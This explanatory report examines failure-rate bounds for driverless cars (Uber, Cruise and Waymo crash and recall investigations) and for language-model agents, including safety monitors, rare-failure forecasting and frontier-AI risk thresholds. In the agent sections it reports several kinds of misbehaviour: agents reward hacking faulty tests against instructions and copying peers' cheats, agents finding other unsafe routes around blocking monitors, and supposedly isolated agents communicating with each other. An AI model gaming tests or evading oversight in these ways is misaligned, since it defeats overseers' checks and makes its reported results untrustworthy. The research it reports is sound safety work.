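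## What investigations of driverless cars found

The accidents and traffic violations that investigators examined show which assumptions about the environment fail in practice, and a formal bound on the cars' failure rates would have needed similar assumptions. These cases did not refute any such bound, because Uber, Cruise and Waymo had not published one. Like the robot experiments, they also cannot show how often each assumption fails.

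### A missing category

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her and predicted her path.

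| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
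| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a person would cross mid-block only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

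The car was about 110 metres away when it first detected the pedestrian. It needed about 28 metres to stop at the hardest braking the software allowed, but it was only about 22 metres away when the software predicted that she would be in its path. The software then delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it was designed not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent a crash. Uber's system had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how she walked.

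The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the safety operator's failure to watch the road. She was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Because her job was to catch the software's mistakes, a failure-rate calculation would have needed an assumption about how attentive she was. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

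A model checker could have revealed this weakness only if an engineer had included mid-block crossings in the environment model. A simulator would also have needed them, but test catalogues now often include such crossings, as the one for Autoware did. Calibration data could have shown large prediction errors for people crossing mid-block if Uber had recorded enough of these crossings and analysed them separately.

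Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but this record was little help in judging their risk. Even if none of those trips had ended with a car hitting a pedestrian, the record would only have bounded the probability of such a collision at about 1 in 17,000 per trip. It also would not have counted failures that an attentive operator kept from causing a collision.

A more recent case may also involve a missing category. In November 2026 a Waymo on a California freeway tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Officers create this kind of "traffic break" by weaving slowly across all lanes with their lights on, for example so that someone can clear debris ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*). The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important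 Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hogan had not known what a traffic break was before moving to California, but stayed behind the police car anyway when caught in one. Human drivers can often cope with a situation they have no category for, but software may need a cautious default.

### A wrong inference about an event

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her as well and stopped. According to the recall report Cruise filed the following month, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging her forward. Pulling over is reasonable after a sideswipe, but not when someone is under the car. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would remain stopped after a similar collision.

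Simulated tests can easily miss this kind of error because many end at the first collision, as the drives of Huang and colleagues did. A bound on the number of crashes would also miss it, since the crash counts once whether or not the car moves afterwards. A model checker could have shown that pulling over was dangerous, but only if the environment model included a person under the car and some chance of misjudging the impact. Calibration would have required recordings of similar collisions, and there are very few.

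Cruise estimated that, with the old software, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was lower would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision.

Waymo's recall over police hand signals seems to involve a similar error. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer directing traffic and then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. The software apparently did not treat the officer's last instruction as still in force. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall on 19 November. Once someone had thought of this case, they could easily test it in a simulator by hiding the officer for a few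 seconds at different moments.

### A wrong motion prediction

On 11 December 2023 a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Waymo described the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck and stuck out into the Waymo's lane, and the software predicted its motion incorrectly. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo called this combination of vehicles exceptionally rare. It updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January.

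Calibration seems the best suited of the four kinds of evidence to this error, because it measures how far predictions are from what happens. A margin set in advance from ordinary traffic would probably have been too narrow for the pickup, but one that adjusts during the drive can widen when a prediction keeps being wrong. At 9 centimetres per miss, as in the earlier example, it would widen by a metre after about 11 misses. If the car made ten predictions a second, each looking two seconds ahead, that would take a little over three seconds. This might have been enough, since the Waymo approached from behind at a low relative speed.

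Waymo's problem with school buses also involved prediction. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped for such buses but drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car move.

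Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to this behaviour.

When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it reasoned that earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. If Waymo's explanation is right, those 100 million miles could not have revealed the defect, which first appeared in the August release. Simulation was much more likely to reveal it, because a stopped school bus is a familiar situation that a company can replay with every new release. The test does have to run long enough to show whether the car stays stopped.

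### One cause, many cars

The tow truck in Phoenix did not stop after the first collision, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. If each of the 444 cars had a one in a million chance per day of such a crash, and the crashes were independent, two would happen on the same day about once in ten million days. But all the cars had the same defect and the pickup was still on the road, so after the first crash a second was fairly likely.

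Waymo's freeway incidents in spring 2026 also came in clusters. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

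These 13 entries come from only three days, which can make a rate estimated from them more uncertain. If all 13 were independent, the 95% Poisson interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.7 times the observed rate. If each day counts as one event, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 times the observed rate.

Cars can also rely on the same remote workers. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out many traffic lights, and Waymo had to take its cars off the road. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* says the cars could not operate without working signals. Waymo said instead that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm, and that so many requests came at once that the replies were delayed.

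An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get five. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute, 400 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to request help will wait 20 minutes. An environment model in which help always arrives within seconds would be wrong during the power cut, even though it would be accurate on nearly every other day of the year.

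Engineers usually calculate or simulate the risk from one car at a time, so they would miss a queue like this, though a simulation of the whole fleet could include it. Conformal prediction doesn't rule out such clusters either. Mileage data contain the clusters, but a company that publishes only a rate per million miles hides them.

### Repairs that did not hold

After the school-bus update, Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around stopped buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Washington Times reported that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said high safety standards meant recognising when the company's behaviour should be better. But the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made updates. The district's total had reached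 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026), and the district said the violations had continued after the recall.

One of the January incidents had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and requested confirmation from a remote worker in Michigan of whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The software had stopped the car correctly and requested the right information, so it could have passed a test of the software alone.

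On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the repair was adequate. The agency said that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported finishing the update. The query covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding that the repair failed and that the total number of incidents is not public.

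Even if the repair made incidents less frequent per mile, most of them could have come after it, because Waymo drove far more miles afterward. At two million miles a week, the company drove about 18 million miles between mid-September 2025, when the faulty release reached most cars, and mid-November. It drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026. If the repair had cut the rate of incidents per mile to a quarter of its earlier level, about 58% of the incidents in those two periods would still have come after it.

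In reply to the query, Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Twelve citations in 18 million miles is one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate and Waymo's 2026 mileage, we would expect roughly 50 citations between April and early November, excluding the summer holidays. If police and school districts kept watching as closely as before, the lack of citations is good evidence that Waymo had improved a lot by the spring. It is also consistent with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents could have happened between November and March.

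Waymo's fix for freeway construction zones has a worse record so far. The company stopped driving on freeways in May 2026, changed the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and gave its staff more ways to intervene. Every car capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June. Rivers reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

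Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and on 19 November filed a second recall, which covers 4,488 cars according to Rivers. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a permanent repair. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo described the recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety. Keeping the cars off freeways is a more dependable remedy than another software update, because it works even if some of the causes haven't been found.

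Replaying recorded incidents in a simulator can confirm that an update removes a known cause, but it can't rule out other causes. Driving new miles can, but it takes a long time. To show at 95% confidence that school-bus citations had fallen to a tenth of the old rate, Waymo would have needed to drive 45 million miles without one, which would take more than five months at two million miles a week. It filed its recall report about three weeks after finishing the update.

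### Few injuries and many violations

Waymo's serious-crash rate is far below the human benchmark, even though its cars have repeatedly broken the same traffic rules. This is possible because most violations don't injure anyone. A car that passes a school bus hits a child only if a child is in its path and the car fails to stop in time. According to Waymo's recall report, the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions kept working while its cars passed the buses.

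If Waymo had illegally passed school buses at the rate of those 12 citations throughout its 271.3 million driverless miles, it would have committed about 180 violations. If 1 in 1,000 of them had seriously injured someone, they would have added about 0.2 serious crashes to the three in Waymo's record. If 1 in 20 had, they would have added nine, and the total of 12 would still be far below the 58 expected of human drivers. Waymo's cars could therefore have a low overall injury rate and still be a serious danger to children near school buses.

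Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeway miles, so the incidents in freeway construction zones could not have changed its results.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus in Austin, four of them before the Waymo did. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers commit this violation. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered as well as the number of violations.

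Violations are still useful evidence because they are much more common than injuries. The school-bus defect produced 12 citations in about two months, while Waymo has had roughly one serious crash per 90 million miles. But violations give only a weak bound on harm. Twelve citations without a collision show, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a collision per cited violation is below about 22%.

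## Bounds for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action, such as running a command, editing a file or steering a household robot. Researchers have tried most of the methods described so far on such agents, but usually in simulation and with few runs. These agents are hard to describe as a set of states, because their next action can depend on anything they have read since the task began. Developers also run many copies of one model side by side, so a single weakness can cause many failures at once.

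### A Markov chain built from logs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that predicts whether an agent is heading for an unsafe state. The paper's example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

Someone who knows the domain first picks the yes-or-no facts that matter to the rule, which here are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, so three facts give at most eight states. The program translates logged runs into sequences of states and counts how often one state leads to another. In the example, 31 of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, agent in kitchen" lead to "stove on", so the Markov chain gives that transition a probability of 16.8%.

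Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that a transition missing from the logs does not get a probability of zero. If a state has 184 recorded exits and three possible successors, one of which never occurred, that successor gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. This is better than leaving the transition out, as the analysis of the taxiing aircraft did, but the added 1 is only a convention. After 184 exits without the transition, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 1.6%.

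The PRISM model checker then calculates, for each state, the probability that the agent will stay safe from there on. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a chosen limit. For instance, if the limit is 0.9 and the probability is 0.86, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule and the risky transition. The monitor can also stop the agent.

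### What thirty runs can support

Wang and colleagues adapt a theorem to calculate how many logged runs the chain needs. To get a calculated probability within 0.1 of the true one at 95% confidence, they need between 185 and 1,016 runs if they check a single safety property and use plain counts. The Okamoto formula also gives 185 for that margin. Using plain counts means again assuming that unseen transitions are impossible. A stronger guarantee, which covers many properties at once and uses the added 1s, requires from 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household agent.

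The stronger guarantee would require too many samples to be achievable for driving. The car stays in the same state on more than 99.9% of steps, so the outcome of a drive depends on tiny probabilities of changing state, and small errors in those probabilities grow over the drive. The factor that measures this growth is between 10 million and 100 million, and the required sample size rises with its square.

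Wang and colleagues ran each scenario 30 times. They say this is too few to certify anything, but they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful anyway. By the Okamoto formula, 30 runs give a margin of about 0.25, so a calculated probability of 0.86 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.61 to 1. Even the full guarantee could not show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10, because its margin is 0.1. A margin of 0.001 would take about 1.8 million runs.

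The first test used Apollo, a driving system that contains no language model, in simulated scenarios that led to a collision or a traffic violation. With a limit of 0.3, the monitor warns only when the calculated probability of a violation exceeds 70%. At that limit, it warned before the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 15.84 seconds ahead, and raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came with a limit of 0.7, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was then 100%, so the warnings did not distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones.

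The second test used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to control a simulated household agent.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

A limit of 0.9 allows a calculated risk of at most 10%. Stopping the agent kept the observed rate well below 10%, but most tasks went unfinished. When the agent was warned instead, 14.1% of runs were still unsafe. An agent can ignore a warning, and the chain was built from logs of agents that had received no warnings, so it may not describe how an agent behaves after one. The same problem arises when pedestrians react to a bolder robot.

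The guarantee covers errors from having too few runs but not, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, errors from a poor choice of states. For example, the chain gives the same risk to two agents in the kitchen with the stove on, even if only one has just read a recipe that says to leave the pot for an hour.

### How little else there is

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. They found 38 studies but no system that gives a formal guarantee for a whole task. Monitoring during a run is the most developed way of enforcing safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow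 settings. They also cite a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions by a household agent, which is the same result as the drop from 40.6% to 14.1% in the table above.

When language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. If a rule is mistranslated, a proof about it can be correct and still bound the wrong failure.

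A single study of agents that carry out transactions also found that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The agents found other unsafe routes. A limit per action is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a whole task. If a blocked agent kept trying, and each unsafe attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting through, there would be a 52% chance that at least one of its first 12 attempts succeeded.

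### Three layers of assumptions and guarantees

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms and bring water if a resident needs it. Before the robot moves, a first layer can check that its plan matches the instructions and the home's rules. A second layer can determine whether the robot is within its operational design domain only after the sensors have read the surroundings. It can then block the visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. A third layer monitors the movement itself and limits, for example, the arm's force.

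Each layer has a contract that gives the probability that the layer provides its guarantee if its assumption is true. That guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each of the three guarantees holds with probability 0.99, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, however the failures are related. If engineers know how often each layer succeeds when the earlier ones have succeeded, they can multiply those three rates to get the exact probability of a safe run.

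Bensalem and colleagues point out that if the same language model supports several layers, one fault could make them all fail together. The true risk would then be below their 3% bound, because simultaneous failures reduce the chance that at least one layer fails. Shared faults increase the risk in a system where the layers back each other up, so that harm requires all three to fail. Three independent layers would all fail once in a million runs, but if one fault disabled all three, it could be once in a hundred. The formula of Bensalem and colleagues does not help with that case.

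Nobody yet has good figures to put into the contracts. Bensalem and colleagues present no experiment, and they note that developers would have to re-estimate every probability whenever they replaced the language model. Each step of a run depends on the previous ones, so the usual sample-size formulas don't apply to steps. Counting whole runs avoids this problem but provides far fewer observations. The argument for at least three layers is also clearer for a robot than for an agent that only edits files, because that agent's "movement" is a series of commands that the earlier layers could inspect in advance.

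### Forecasting rare answers

A developer may test a language model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that such a test would miss. A language model's output is partly random, so a request that gets a refusal 9,999 times might get a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues base their predictions on the chance that each test request gets a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability.

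Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. To predict how high these will go, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 request in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

−log(−log Q(n))

rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger n.

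In an example with invented numbers, 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability above e⁻¹⁶ (about 1 in 9 million), and 1 in 1,000 has one above e⁻⁸ (about 1 in 3,000). The exponent halves as n grows from 100 to 1,000. If that pattern continues, 1 request in 10,000 will be above e⁻⁴ (about 1 in 55), and 1 in 100,000 will be above e⁻² (about 1 in 7). A tester who tried 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but 100,000 requests would probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once in every seven tries.

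To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated the probability that Anthropic's Claude models would give one fixed harmful answer to each request. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these probabilities to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50.

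The predictions were too low 34% of the time. That may be acceptable in a forecast, but a 95% confidence bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates, which would be the first step towards turning the forecasts into bounds.

They also tested choices that an agent might face, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. They asked multiple-choice questions and varied the standing instructions that prepare a model for a particular job. The average error in the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05. However, the questions were artificial, and what a model says it would do may differ from what it does with real tools.

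All these forecasts assume that later requests resemble the tested ones. In the experiments, the two sets of requests were similar because the same program generated both. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they warn that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

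Angell and colleagues estimated these chances by importance sampling, the method that made a robot's wheels slip more often in simulation. They altered the model's internal signals so that it gave harmful answers more readily, then weighted each answer by how probable it was for the original model compared with the altered one. This took a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples. As before, most estimates will be too low if the original model occasionally gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered one almost never gives. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, but they compared their results with 10,000 ordinary answers to each request, which cannot confirm a probability far below 1 in 10,000.

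Both studies concern single answers, but an agent's run may contain hundreds of steps. Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to conversations by simulating the user. The estimate would then depend on an environment model, so errors in the simulated user would carry over into the estimate.

### Right once and right every time

Even on easy tasks, it matters whether a model must succeed once or repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

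If consistency means four successes, independent errors at those rates would produce scores between 0.96⁴ and 0.98⁴, or 85% to 92%, which is roughly what Kelly and colleagues found. The five models' errors do seem scattered, since no model failed every try in any family. Scattered errors are hard to guard against because there is no specific set of questions to keep away from the model.

An agent that needed 50 correct steps in a row, each with a 97% chance of being correct, would finish only 22% of its tasks. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, and 3% is not a typical error rate because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising. But estimating how often an agent fails at a task still requires converting the failure rate per answer, just as Butler and Finelli converted rates per input to rates per mission.

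A second agent could also catch many scattered errors if its errors were independent of the first agent's. Independence is much less plausible once the agents can see each other's work.

### Agents that copy each other

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Vaid linked the agents in 12 networks of 256, where each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

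Suppose a developer has a second agent redo each piece of work after seeing the first agent's version, and harm occurs only if both cheat. Someone who assumed independence would calculate

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 1 in 2,500. If the second agent cheats 44% of the time after seeing a cheat, the probability is

0.02 × 0.44 = 0.0088

or about 1 in 114, which is 22 times higher. With a third agent that also sees the cheating, the independent calculation gives 8 in a million and the other one gives 0.0039, nearly 500 times as much. The third agent was supposed to make harm 50 times rarer, but it makes it only about 2.3 times rarer.

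These factors apply to one OpenAI model on a task designed to tempt it. In another of Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But with GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the shared record raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. The experiment varied only the number of cheats in the record, so copying probably explains the increase.

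An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread to 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected work. A calculation that credited the reviewer with stopping 99% of cheats would omit these 59 cases. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, they held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

Dependence between agents also makes a record of no cheating less informative. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. If the agents were independent, the rule of three would bound the cheating rate at about 1 in 1,000. But Vaid counts each agent once per round, and the totals imply that these agents belonged to just four networks. If cheating tends to either spread through a network or not take hold at all, there were effectively only four trials, which bound the chance of an outbreak at about 53%. The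 networks all worked on the same problem, so even four may overstate the number of independent trials.

Developers also cannot assume that agents are separate. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had communicated with each other. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that this communication helped undesired behaviour spread among them, though how much it helped is unclear.

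### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to calculate bounds for systems far more capable than a household agent. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a design with three parts. The first is a world model, their term for an environment model, which should represent ignorance, for example by using ranges for unknown probabilities. The second is a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can check this proof, which may show that harm is impossible or only that its probability is below some limit.

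The corridor robot is a very small example. Its Markov chain is the world model, "leave the lane on at most 1 trip in 40" could be the specification, and a model checker that calculates 1 in 46 is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will help people write world models and proofs for much larger problems.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that uses many hypotheses about the world rather than a single world model. For each action the agent proposes, the guardrail calculates a bound on the probability of harm in the agent's current situation. Suppose an agent wants to delete an old folder, and the evidence so far supports three hypotheses (the numbers are invented).

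| Hypothesis | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the folder | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Another program sometimes reads it | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| It has the only copy of customer records | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The probability of harm, averaged over the hypotheses, is about 0.014. For a more cautious estimate, the guardrail multiplies the two numbers in each row and uses the chance of harm from the row with the largest product as the bound. Here the products are 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.009, so the bound is 0.9 and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

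The bound is valid whenever the true hypothesis is the most probable one. The selected hypothesis is then no more probable than the true one, but the product of its probability and its chance of harm is at least as large, so its chance of harm must be at least as high. If the observations are independent and can distinguish the hypotheses, the true one will eventually become the most probable.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because each action affects what it observes next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues keep every hypothesis that is still plausible enough and use the highest chance of harm that any of them predicts. This works because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's probability never falls below δ times its starting value. If that probability started at 0.01 and δ is 0.05, a guardrail that keeps every hypothesis above 0.0005 will keep the true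 one with at least 95% probability. Up to 2,000 hypotheses could be above that level, and one of them may well predict disaster from a harmless action.

The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list from the start, and the Uber crash shows how a list can omit it. The probabilities are also difficult to compute, and approximating them with a neural network would add computation error. Bengio and colleagues present their results as theory and leave such practical problems open.

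### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols and is only as good as the match between those symbols and the world. Dickson argues that nobody can achieve a good enough match for the most serious threats. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require an accurate model of how it affects the human body, and measurements of the body's condition that nobody can make. Experience with much simpler systems supports part of this argument, since BERT 2, the robot that handed over a table leg, failed far more often than calculated.

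Supporters of the proposal answer that they promised only a guarantee relative to a stated world model, not certainty about the world. Engineers already rely on such guarantees for aircraft and bridges, and because the model is stated, critics can see exactly which assumptions to attack. The model can be deliberately pessimistic where knowledge is poor, and it can cover a narrow task instead of the whole world. Dalrymple and colleagues would also compare its predictions with observations while the system runs, and switch to a safe fallback if the two disagree.

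The answer is convincing for some systems and weak for others. Pessimistic ranges help only if they contain the true value, and somebody has to decide how wide they should be. Monitoring helps if it detects a mismatch between predictions and observations before harm occurs. A robot that slips more often than predicted can slow down after a few slips, but the first sign that a DNA sequence is dangerous may be that people fall ill.

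The proposal looks most practical for software agents that can act in only a few ways. If an agent can only write to one folder, the environment model consists mainly of the operating system's permission rules, which engineers can read and test. If it can also send email, the environment model has to include how people will respond, which nobody can specify nearly as precisely.

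## Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). A company can set two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, for example "less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people". A capability threshold is an ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. Almost all the thresholds companies have set so far are capability thresholds.

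### What the current texts limit

| Text | Severity | Probability | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | In words ("catastrophic") | In words ("significantly more likely") | Four thresholds, none for cyberattacks |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage per incident | OpenAI estimates it but gives no limit | Tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control |
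| Google's framework, April 2026 | In words ("severe") | In words ("acceptable") | Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| EU code of practice | No figure | Companies must estimate it, with no numerical limit | Companies define their own |
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No figure | None |

The four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI systems that have access to sensitive assets, and automated research. Automated research has the most precise definition. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. If computing power and efficiency together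 normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would bring two years' gains, or an 81-fold improvement, in one year.

For weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not define "significantly". It presents its recommendations as industry-wide ones that it cannot commit to following alone. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

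OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, defines severity numerically but sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers it when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It relies on capability tiers and safety margins. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier when it could not rule that out.

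Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a critical capability level needs safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google decides what is acceptable case by case and acknowledges that the judgement is often partly subjective. It also considers what other companies have released, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards. If every company reasoned this way, the total risk could keep rising.

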